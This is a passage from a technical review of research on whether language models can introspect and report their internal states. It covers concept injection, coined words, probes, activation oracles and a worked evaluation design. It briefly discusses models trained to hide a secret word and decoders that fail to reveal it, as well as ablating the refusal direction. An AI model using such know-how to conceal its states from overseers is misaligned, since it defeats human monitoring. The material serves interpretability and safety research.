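Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort.

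In experiments on sampling temperature, researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. They requested a "factual" sentence in some prompts and a "crazy" one in others. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

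The models did no better than chance when they judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, even when the sentences were their own. Their reports seem to follow the style of the text, which any reader can see.

By this standard, labelling sentences by the first principal component isn't introspection either, because a classifier that uses only word vectors does at least as well as Llama with far less computation. This result doesn't rule out privileged access in a better-designed version of the task.

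### Keeping the text fixed

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tried to remove the clues in the text. They require a quantity that the model can recover because its internal states encode it, but that an outsider can't reliably recover from the model's input and output alone. In their September 2026 redesign, a model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it sees a score calculated from its activations and tries to raise that score. The instructions don't explain the score.

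They compared sessions that rewarded opposite values of the same property, such as positive and negative sentiment. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. These differences were all small, at less than half a standard deviation in the activations, and they were inconsistent across models. Qwen3-8B produced 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B only 6. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found no effect in seven of ten models. In the other three, the shifts were at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

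These experiments test whether a model can change a state, which may be harder than reporting it. People can notice their heart is racing without being able to slow it down. The weak results are therefore little evidence about whether models can report their activations, but the design shows how to stop a model from succeeding by reading or choosing suitable words.

### Changing the state behind the same words

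The corresponding test for reporting keeps the text the same and changes the activations. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using questions that contain a false claim. One prompt claims, citing Encyclopedia Britannica, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asks who made the car (the correct answer is Nissan).

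While the model reasoned about its answer, the researchers copied its activations into a separate prompt about an unspecified subject and checked whether the continuation mentioned Fiat or Nissan. They measured how dominant each answer was inside the model by how often its name appeared, averaged over layers and positions. They sorted these values into low, middle and high, labelled 1 to 3. In the reporting task, the model saw 30 questions with their labels and had to label new questions without answering them.

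Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the same labels. The input was only the unprocessed word vectors for two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat".

| Model and answer measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

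Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but that baseline is too low because some labels were more common than others. On a measure that gives all three labels equal weight, the models scored 0.40 to 0.46, while always giving the most common label scored 0.17 to 0.24. The 0.24 score implies that one label made up about 56% of the cases in at least one set, so always choosing it would have matched or beaten the models on plain accuracy.

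The comparison with the classifiers is also uneven, since the classifiers learned from about 450 questions and the models from 30. It shows that the two names contain enough information to predict the labels, perhaps because models have firmer knowledge of well-known things, but not that an outsider with the same 30 examples would do as well.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues give two reasons to think that the models use more than the text. First, Llama and Gemma each predicted their own labels better than the other's on questions where the two models' internal states differed. Similarity alone could explain this result. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) explain in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model always resembles itself more than another model, so its judgments should fit its own behaviour best even without any special access. They compared 21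 open models, including copies that differed only in their random starting point, on grammar and word prediction. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

The second, stronger reason comes from an experiment in which the researchers injected activations encoding the false answer while the model read the question, without changing the question's wording. Gemma then labelled the dominance of the false answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. In Llama, "high" labels for the false answer rose from 7% to 24%, and "low" labels for the true answer rose from 23% to 73%. Injecting an unrelated answer at the same strength moved the labels by an average of 0.09 points on the three-point scale, compared with 0.52 for the false answer, so a general reaction to any injection can't explain most of the change.

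These reports depend on the model's activations, which a reader of the text can't see, and this answers part of the objection. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model may work out the label from the names, and that injecting "Fiat" changes the input to this calculation. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the injected content could produce the same result. They also chose each injected vector because they could read the false answer from it with their measure, so the test isn't independent of the labels.

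This task also differs from reporting a current state because the labels describe what happens when the model reasons its way to an answer, but in the labelling task the model only reads the question. It may therefore be predicting how it would respond. Although the label is a number, the states concern things with names, such as Fiat and Nissan, because the measure can only find answers that the model puts into words.

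### Labels that the text can't give away

An evaluator could combine injection with learning from examples to test unnamed states. For each sentence, a coin toss decides whether to inject pattern 17 or pattern 23, and the label records which one. The sentences then contain no information about the labels, so an outsider who sees only the text can't do better than 50%. The evaluator would run the same test with two named concepts, such as bread and ocean, at matched strength, and compare how many examples the model needs for the named and unnamed pairs.

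The injection should stop before the model gives its answer. The evaluator should also swap the two labels in half the sessions, in case one pattern makes the model more likely to answer "1" to any question. A second version would compare pattern 17 with no injection. If the model learns to tell "present" from "absent" but can't learn to tell 17 from 23, it detects the patterns without identifying them, as the common-guess explanation predicts. If it learns to tell 17 from 23 as quickly as bread from ocean, any failure to describe them in free answers would be due to a lack of words.

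Accuracy alone can't be compared across tasks, because some labels are easier to infer from the text and others are harder to learn even with full access. One way to correct for both is to calculate

G = (A_model − A_text) / (A_full − A_text)

A_model is the model's accuracy, A_text is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the words, and A_full is the accuracy of a classifier that sees all the activations. Both classifiers learn from the same examples as the model. G is 0 if the model does no better than the text classifier and 1 if it does as well as the activation classifier. The figures in this table are invented.

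| Labels | A_text | A_model | A_full | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality direction | 85% | 85% | 95% | 0 |
| First principal component | 80% | 78% | 95% | −0.13 |
| Pattern 17 or 23, chosen by coin toss | 50% | 65% | 95% | 0.33 |

The model is most accurate on morality, but only its answers about the two unnamed patterns show that it uses information from its activations that isn't in the text.

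## Coining new words for model states

Researchers can teach a model temporary labels or add lasting new words to its vocabulary, as English speakers invented "doomscrolling". Models also sometimes make up words when they describe themselves.

### Are ordinary words enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. One of their examples is the work of Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players had not known, then taught them to four top grandmasters.

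Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words would make model concepts that have no ready word quick to mention and easy to combine with other words. New words would also keep researchers from mistaking a model's concept for a familiar human one. Someone who finds a "sentiment neuron" in a model may assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment. The label "sentiment-M", with M for machine, is a reminder that the two may differ.

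One objection to coining new words is that a long description in ordinary words would do just as well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but they reply that people without the word "house" would have to describe one every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But if existing words are enough, an evaluator can largely make up for a missing word by letting the model answer in a paragraph.

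Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where a paragraph of description might fail. A feature responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music and a late exception to a legal rule. "Broken expectation" roughly fits, but the model may be tracking something more exact. Even if the model listed everything that activates the feature, a reader might still not see what the cases have in common. A new word wouldn't explain the feature either. Researchers can already call it "pattern 17", so a new word adds something only if the model can use it too.

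### How to teach a model a new word

A model begins processing each token with a vector called its embedding. In neologism learning, researchers add a token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B. To teach it a word for short answers, which we can write as "~short", they took ordinary questions and added "Give me a ~short answer." They paired each question x with a short answer y⁺ and the model's usual long answer y⁻. Training then looked for the embedding e that minimised the average loss:

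min over e of E[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)]

The loss L falls as the short answer becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the long one. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves as before when the new word is absent.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, a step they call self-verbalisation. The training examples had shown the behaviour without describing it, but Gemma still described a word trained on incorrect answers as calling for responses that showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

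Such a description could be a lucky guess or an invention. The plug-in test checks it by putting the description in place of the new word and measuring how much of the behaviour returns:

gap closed = (x − base) / (training − base)

Here x is the score with the description, "base" is the model's usual score, and "training" is the score of the training examples. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the short training answers averaged 90. One of Gemma's synonyms for ~short was "precise". Asking for a "precise" answer reduced the average to 451 words, which closed (787 − 451)/(787 − 90) = 48% of the gap.

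| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words. This seems to support the objection, but the researchers had produced all seven behaviours with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so good descriptions existed from the start. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports a similar result in a Mistral model. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers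 suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

Hewitt and colleagues trained another word, whose meaning comes closer to being hard to put into words, on answers to which a Gemini model gave a higher probability than to a reference answer. That definition is short, but it doesn't explain how to write such an answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. Asking a model to explain a word like this would test self-verbalisation better than asking about brevity.

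### What the plug-in test can miss

A description can pass the plug-in test without being correct. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but it was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Nonsense counts as a wrong answer, but the training instructions had specified factual errors or other flaws.

The long descriptions also contain more than Gemma's own account. A Gemini model wrote each one after reading Gemma's replies to 12 questions, and those replies often displayed the behaviour. When asked to describe the answers that the flattery word calls for, Gemma once called them "almost robotic" and overly formal, but in other replies it told the reader "You're simply the best". Gemini's summary asked for warm compliments, which Gemini could have inferred from the flattery itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this also happened with the word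 "like". The 83% average therefore overstates what Gemma could explain. An evaluator should pass along only definitions that don't display the behaviour.

### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post, describes an early, informal experiment in which the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One was "lack", which they first took for a negative result. They then asked Gemma for a "lack answer" to each question, and the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave little more than a list of ingredients.

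The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been exposed to the new word. Asking it for a "lack answer" reduced the median length of its answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they cause the same behaviour in models.

"Lack" closed about 65% of the gap, less than the 86% for "statement", a synonym people would find easier to understand. But "lack" may have captured something else. According to the blog post, "lack" and the trained word both led to a terse tone, while an explicit request for a single sentence did not. Asking for a "record answer" had no effect on length, so the shortening wasn't just a reaction to an odd request.

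Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect the embedding each new word started from more than what the word was trained to mean. The researchers started the word for using "like" often from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. They started ~short from "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact" and "precise". Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms come from the behaviour.

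If "lack" is a genuine case, a report can be accurate and still mean nothing to a human reader. If a model answered "lack" whenever pattern 17 was present, a grader looking for a sensible description would mark it wrong, although another model might be able to use the word. The explanation that comes with a word may not help. Gemma wrote that its new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which was made up, and then listed "lack" among the synonyms. An evaluator should therefore score the word and the explanation separately.

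### Behaviours are not internal states

All these words stand for ways of answering, such as briefly or with flattery. Nobody injected a state and asked the model to name it, and the experiments don't show that a new word helps a model report what is happening inside it.

The new words also work only as input. Hewitt and colleagues let Gemma read them but prevented it from writing them. Park and colleagues removed this restriction. When they asked Mistral about their word for child-friendly answers, it produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, because the model's training answers had never contained it. A strange word in a self-report may likewise be a failed attempt at a known token.

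An evaluator could adapt the method by collecting the answers a model gives while pattern 17 is injected and training a new word to reproduce them. The model's definition of that word would describe the pattern's effect on text. To use the word in reports, the model would also need a row for it in the unembedding matrix and training on when to write it. This would teach the label by training instead of by example, so the evaluator would again have to make sure the text doesn't reveal the answer.

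An embedding far from all existing words doesn't show that its meaning is new. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes tokens trained to represent instructions such as answering in French. The French token's nearest neighbour was "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. A token that combined two instructions had no neighbour above about 0.10, which is close to chance, although the English word "and" names its function.

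### Words that models produce on their own

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) studied the vocabulary that models use in very long self-descriptions. Dadfar prompted the model to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "What are you?" The model was to invent vocabulary for what it found, if anything, and finish with a single word or nothing. The prompt didn't include any suggested words.

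Dadfar ran this 50 times each on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B and recorded the activations at one layer for every token. For each run, he counted the words in families of related words, such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and compared the counts with measures of how the size of the activations changed over the run. As a control, the models wrote 25 texts for each family on topics that naturally call for the same words, such as roller coasters.

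| Word family | Activation measure | Correlation in self-descriptions | Correlation in other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loop" (Llama) | Similarity in size from one token to the next | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| "Surge" (Llama) | Largest size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "Mirror" (Qwen) | Strength of slow rises and falls | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| "Expand" (Qwen) | Strength of slow rises and falls | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| "Resonance" (Qwen) | Largest size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

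Llama used "loop" words about nine times as often in the other texts, but in those texts the words had almost no relation to the activations. Dadfar concludes that models' words can correspond to their computation when the models examine themselves. "Surge" is an exception, since its correlation with the activations was at least as strong in texts about ocean waves and financial markets.

The control is weaker than it looks. With 50 runs in one group and 25 in the other, correlations of 0.44 and 0.05 differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference for "resonance" could also easily be chance. The differences for "mirror" and "expand" are about 3 standard errors and harder to attribute to chance.

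The number of possible comparisons also matters. Five word families and six activation measures make 30 possible pairs for Llama alone. The p-value for "loop" was 0.002, and correcting for all 30 would raise it to 0.06. Dadfar corrected for nine tests, saying he chose the pairs by their meaning, but he didn't register them in advance. He also examined and rejected at least two pairs that aren't counted in the nine.

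Length and repetition could produce such correlations without any introspection. Longer outputs contain more of most words, and Dadfar did not correct the word counts for length, arguing that a model that examines itself more deeply also writes more. He did test ten control words, including "the" and "system", and 16 of their 50 correlations with activation measures were significant, when chance would give two or three. Most of the 16 involved the measure of slow rises and falls. For Qwen, these nearly vanished once he divided that measure by length, while the correlations for "mirror" and "expand" remained. But the control word "pull", which the prompt used for each observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with the measure paired with "loop", almost as high as that of "loop" itself.

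A model that gets stuck repeating a passage about loops will write "loop" many times, and its activations will repeat too. Dadfar excluded nine runs with such repetition from a different comparison, but the correlation for "loop" used all 50 of its runs. The model might also notice the repetition by reading its own text, which would fail Lindsey's test of internality. A better test would check whether the activations change where the word appears within a single run, and would compare passages with equal amounts of repetition. Dadfar proposes the within-run check as future work.

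The choice of words is an even greater limitation for studying unnamed states, because "loop" and "mirror" are ordinary English. When Dadfar added a direction associated with self-description to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the model did invent words such as "cerebroflux" and "echoflux", but he did not test whether these words corresponded to anything.

### Testing a coined word

A coined word is useful as a report if the model uses it again for the same state and not for other states. Suppose a model has described pattern 17 with one of three invented words. The evaluator starts new conversations, injects pattern 17, pattern 23 or no pattern, and asks the model whether the word applies. The figures below are made up.

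| Coined word | Applied to pattern 17 | Applied to pattern 23 | Applied with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Echoflux" | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| "Cerebroflux" | 70% | 65% | 2% |
| "Nexarion" | 70% | 68% | 66% |

Only "echoflux" distinguishes the two patterns, with a d′ of 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.2. "Cerebroflux" means little more than "something is there", and the model accepts "nexarion" whatever its state. Injecting only pattern 17 would give all three words the same score. The other patterns should include some close to pattern 17, since a word that separates only very different states is too broad to name one of them.

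The model should also use the word for the same state when the prompt changes. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on the activations of three open models and changed only the examples in the prompt. Examples from the wrong source moved the models' reports towards that source's answers. In Dadfar's study, telling Llama that it was only "statistical pattern-matching" cut its rate of introspective words by about a quarter. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with different instructions and examples while keeping the injected state the same.

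A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the conversation in which the word arose, should also be able to understand it. To check this, evaluators should have the copy use the word to pick out new cases, as in the listener test, rather than just ask it whether the word sounds right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model can give a fluent name to what is only a statistical pattern, and that another model shown the same evidence may find the name coherent.

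The copy has never seen the word, so it may need a definition or a few examples first. It might also guess a meaning from the ordinary words in it, such as "echo" and "flux". The evaluator can check this by giving other copies the same definition or examples with a meaningless label, or with the plain phrase "changing echo". If the meaningless label works equally well, the copies learned the state from the definition or examples rather than from the coined word.

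## States that can be read from outside but are not reported

When an evaluator injects pattern 17, a model might deny any change, whether it is asked for a description, a position or a coined word. Its answers alone don't show why. The evaluator can compare them with the output of a probe trained to recognise pattern 17, which needs no word for the pattern and hasn't been trained to deny having thoughts.

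The evaluator should run the probe on the activations at the token where the answer begins. If the probe finds the pattern just after the injection but not at that token, the pattern may have faded before the model could report it. If the probe still finds it there, the process that produces the answer may have no access to the pattern, the model may lack a word for it, or training may have taught the model to answer no.

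### What a probe leaves open

A probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels by accident, so the evaluator should test it on new ones. Even a probe that passes may read information that the model never uses. Anyone can tell a British car's age from its number plate, but the plate has no effect on how the car runs. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, the evaluator has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the probe's direction w has a length of 1, this operation removes the state from the activations h:

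h ← h − (w · h)w

Suppose a linear probe measures a state by taking the dot product of a direction w = (0.6, −0.8) and the model's activation h = (5, 2). The result is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. Subtracting 1.4w from h gives (4.16, 3.12), for which the probe's output is 0. If the model behaves differently with this new activation, and equally large changes in random directions have less effect, the model was using the state. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may not have been using the state, or the same information may also exist in directions that the probe doesn't measure.

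Researchers can also swap one state for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and researchers exchanged the Jacobian lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed Claude's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Only the first task depended on the "Spanish" state, although the lens showed it in both. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's reports use a state therefore has to test the reports themselves, not just other behaviour.

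In another experiment, a state guided behaviour without appearing in the lens. Claude continued passages whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines at roughly the right place. To do this, it must have kept track of the number of characters, but the lens showed no numbers. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties along the lens directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, Claude answered "46", and the same replacement changed the answer to "65".

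Asking the question had put the count into a form that Claude could report, much as asking for a rating changed the models' states in Martorell and Bianchi's study. But a count has a ready word, and we don't know whether a question can do the same for a state that no word fits.

### Which states reach the model's words

The lens-readable part of the activations holds little at any one position. The same researchers found about 25 lens directions active at a typical position in the middle layers, and these directions together never explained more than 10% of the variance. Most sparse autoencoder features lie outside the lens-readable part, and many of those track low-level grammar and other bookkeeping.

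Reports of an injected concept seem to depend almost entirely on this small part. When the researchers injected only the rest of a concept vector, Claude seldom named the concept, even at several times the strength. They suspected that later layers were converting some of the rest back into lens directions, so they held the concept's lens readings at the values they would have had without the injection. Nearly all the remaining reports disappeared.

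This is weaker evidence of a naming bias than it looks, because the lens is built in a way that favours words and the researchers counted a report as successful only if it named the concept. They didn't test whether Claude could say "yes" or point to the right position when a pattern was outside the part the lens can read.

The study's measurements of the network itself are more informative about unnamed states. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Two vectors of equal length can therefore have very different effects a layer later, which is another reason models might miss random directions.

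Attention also favours the lens directions. The researchers identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copied these directions most strongly and faithfully from one token to another. When they switched these heads off, Claude named injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. A state that these heads don't copy may never reach the tokens where the model writes its answer.

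An evaluator can allow for this by choosing unnamed features that overlap with the lens directions as much as the named concepts do. If the model still reports the named ones more often, a difference in overlap can't be the reason. The evaluator should also report the comparison without this matching, because lacking a word may make a state harder to report by reducing its overlap with the lens directions.

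### A signal that fades before the answer

Sometimes a model's middle layers favour an answer that the model doesn't give, as in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which the injection stops before the question. When the prompt contained only a short description of the procedure, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

The logit lens, however, showed a signal for "yes" at around layer 48 of 64, after the injection in layers 21 to 42. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model had no access to the injection.

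With the document about how a model can access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, and d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2. The results for two larger models don't fit well with the idea that accurate information helps a model introspect. For each model, the table averages the share of injections it detected and the share of empty trials it correctly rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

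| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. The larger Qwen model improved with any document, including a page of meaningless Latin filler. The smaller Qwen model did best, at 84%, with the same filler and a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. It also did better with the explanatory document when it was wrongly told that the researchers had changed its weights. The benefit therefore depends on the model and the wording. An evaluator should try several prompts on both named and unnamed states before concluding from a "no" that the model lacks access to a state.

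When the smaller Qwen model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also measured how much its choice revealed about the concept (the mutual information). A model that always chose correctly would score log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Two layers before the end, Qwen scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. A score of 1.05 bits is about as informative as knowing which half of the list contained the concept. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits.

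So the model carried some information about the concept even under the prompt where it almost always denied an injection. Random noise would not produce this result. But Lederman and Mahowald object that such readouts may show only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A leftover trace of "love" could make the model favour the number beside "love" without recognising anything.

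The middle-layer signal for "yes" is a fairer way to compare named and unnamed states than a list of words, because "yes" is the correct answer for both. An evaluator could compare that signal with the final answer for each state. If the signal were equally strong for both in the middle layers but faded more for unnamed states before the final answer, the naming bias would come from the last few layers. The evaluator would need control questions to rule out a general push towards "yes", as with the answers themselves.

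### How "no" becomes the default answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains part of what happens between an injection and Gemma's answer. The researchers broke the network's computation into features, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, and found two groups of features that affect whether the model detects an injection. "Gate" features are most active when there is no injection, and they push the answer towards "No". "Evidence carriers" become more active as an injection gets stronger, and if they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

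The carriers are concentrated just after the injection, at around layer 38, and the gates are concentrated in layers 45 to 61. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each sensitive to disturbances in certain directions. Some respond to a particular concept, such as a carrier for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they set the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection values on prompts without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Silencing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

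Naming an injected concept relies on largely different parts of the network than detecting it. When the researchers started Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it complete the sentence, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved for injections in later ones. A model may therefore answer "No" about a concept that it could have named if someone had started its answer with "Yes".

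The training that creates this default "No" also makes a "Yes" informative. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell the two cases apart appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After the researchers ran this kind of training themselves, OLMo's hit rate was 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained it on only the better answers, its hit rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate. Preference training on any single subject area helped, so the model didn't need examples about introspection.

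Removing the refusal direction may have lowered Gemma's threshold for answering yes without making it more sensitive. After the removal, its detection rate of 63.8% and false-alarm rate of 7.3% give a d′ of 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8. Its original detection rate of 10.8% would give the same d′ if the true false-alarm rate had been about 0.1%, which an experiment could easily record as zero. We would expect a lower threshold with unchanged sensitivity if the evidence was already present in the model before the removal.

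The gates still work after this change, so they are separate from the refusal direction, and a model can have both obstacles to reporting a state. The researchers also trained a single vector, added to every input, on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection of the new concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms, and the rate at which Gemma both detected and named them rose by 54.7 points. Gemma already had words for these concepts, so its earlier failure to report them was due more to how it answers than to what it could express.

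A model's failure to report pattern 17 might have the same cause. An evaluator can test this by removing the refusal direction and comparing the changes in d′ for named and unnamed states. If the model becomes equally sensitive to both, denial explains the earlier failure better than a lack of vocabulary does. But the gates could themselves produce a naming bias. They stayed more active for concepts that Gemma missed, such as "monuments", than for ones it detected, such as "trees". An unnamed pattern that activates few carriers would also leave the gates active. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an evaluator could do so by reading the gates while injecting pattern 17.

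### Decoders that put activations into words

Instead of asking the model about its state, an evaluator could give its activations to a second model and ask that one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models for this purpose. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, they add a vector v from the original model to the oracle's own activations h:

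h ← h + |h| · v/|v|

Each vector has the same length as the activations it is added to, so an oracle that receives only the vector for pattern 17 gets no information about how strong the pattern was.

The training set contained about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle received activations from a few tokens and had to predict the words before or after them.

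Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. In one test, a Gemma model gave hints about a word it was never supposed to say. The oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the activations. In another, researchers had taught models facts about invented people. Given activations from little more than a person's name, the oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. These facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles weren't just reconstructing the text.

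An oracle still answers in language, so it can have the same naming bias as the model it reads. Its training questions are mostly about things people have words for, such as tone and topic, and "pattern 17" is never a correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle calls pattern 17 "uncertainty", the evaluator again has to work out whether the oracle chose the nearest word or made a common guess.

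In the word-prediction task, an oracle that can't name pattern 17 might still write the kind of text in which the pattern occurs, and a listener could match that text to the right card. An evaluator can compare this method with the oracle's direct descriptions, for both named and unnamed states.

Oracles can also fail to report a state that has an ordinary name. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, expecting each oracle to become especially good at identifying the word hidden by its own copy. The table shows how often the oracles gave the exact word for copies that were trained only on the secret-word game and gave helpful hints.

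| Oracle trained on activations from | Correct secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a model that hid both words. A probe inside the oracles could still read the hidden word well above chance. The correct word dropped in the ranking from the middle layers onwards, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. The failure therefore resembles the fading "yes" in Pearson-Vogel's Qwen model, except that it occurs in the decoder.

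Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the cause. The oracle may have learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in all the activations the oracle trained on but was almost never the right answer. If so, decoders may be especially bad at reporting any state that is always present in a model, with or without a name. The evidence comes from one model and five words, so the effect may not be general.

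A newer kind of decoder includes a check on its own descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a system in which one part describes activations in text and another tries to rebuild them from that text. An evaluator could use the rebuilt activations ĥ to measure how much of a state survives the description. If Δ is the increase in a probe's reading when the state is injected, the share that survives is

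R = Δ(w · ĥ) / Δ(w · h)

Suppose injecting either "bread" or pattern 17 raises its own probe's reading by 4.0. If the reading rises by 3.6 for "bread" and 0.4 for pattern 17 in the rebuilt activations, then R is 90% for "bread" and 10% for pattern 17. The description has lost most of pattern 17, although the probe shows that it was there. A high R would not prove that people can understand the description, since the two parts of the system could come to use words in a private sense, as Gemma did with "lack". To check this, the evaluator can give the same text to a listener who has never seen the decoder's descriptions.

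## A worked evaluation from design to verdict

A model that describes pattern 17 badly may lack a word for it or may barely register it. To find out which, an evaluator can test the same states with and without words and compare the results. The example below does this for 40 nameable and 40 unnamed states. Its scores are invented for illustration, but the figures from named studies are real.

### The design

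The evaluator takes the unnamed states from several sources, mainly poorly labelled autoencoder features and rules that need a paragraph to explain. The two groups match on length, effect on behaviour and the other properties that affect reports. Each state gets 50 trials in each of three formats, for a total of 12,000:

- Description: the evaluator injects a state, stops, and asks the model to describe it in a few sentences. A listener reads the answer and picks the matching card from ten, all from the same group of states.
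- Localisation: the model picks the altered sentence out of ten. Each state appears five times in each position. The main score ignores the answer "none" and uses the position that scores highest.
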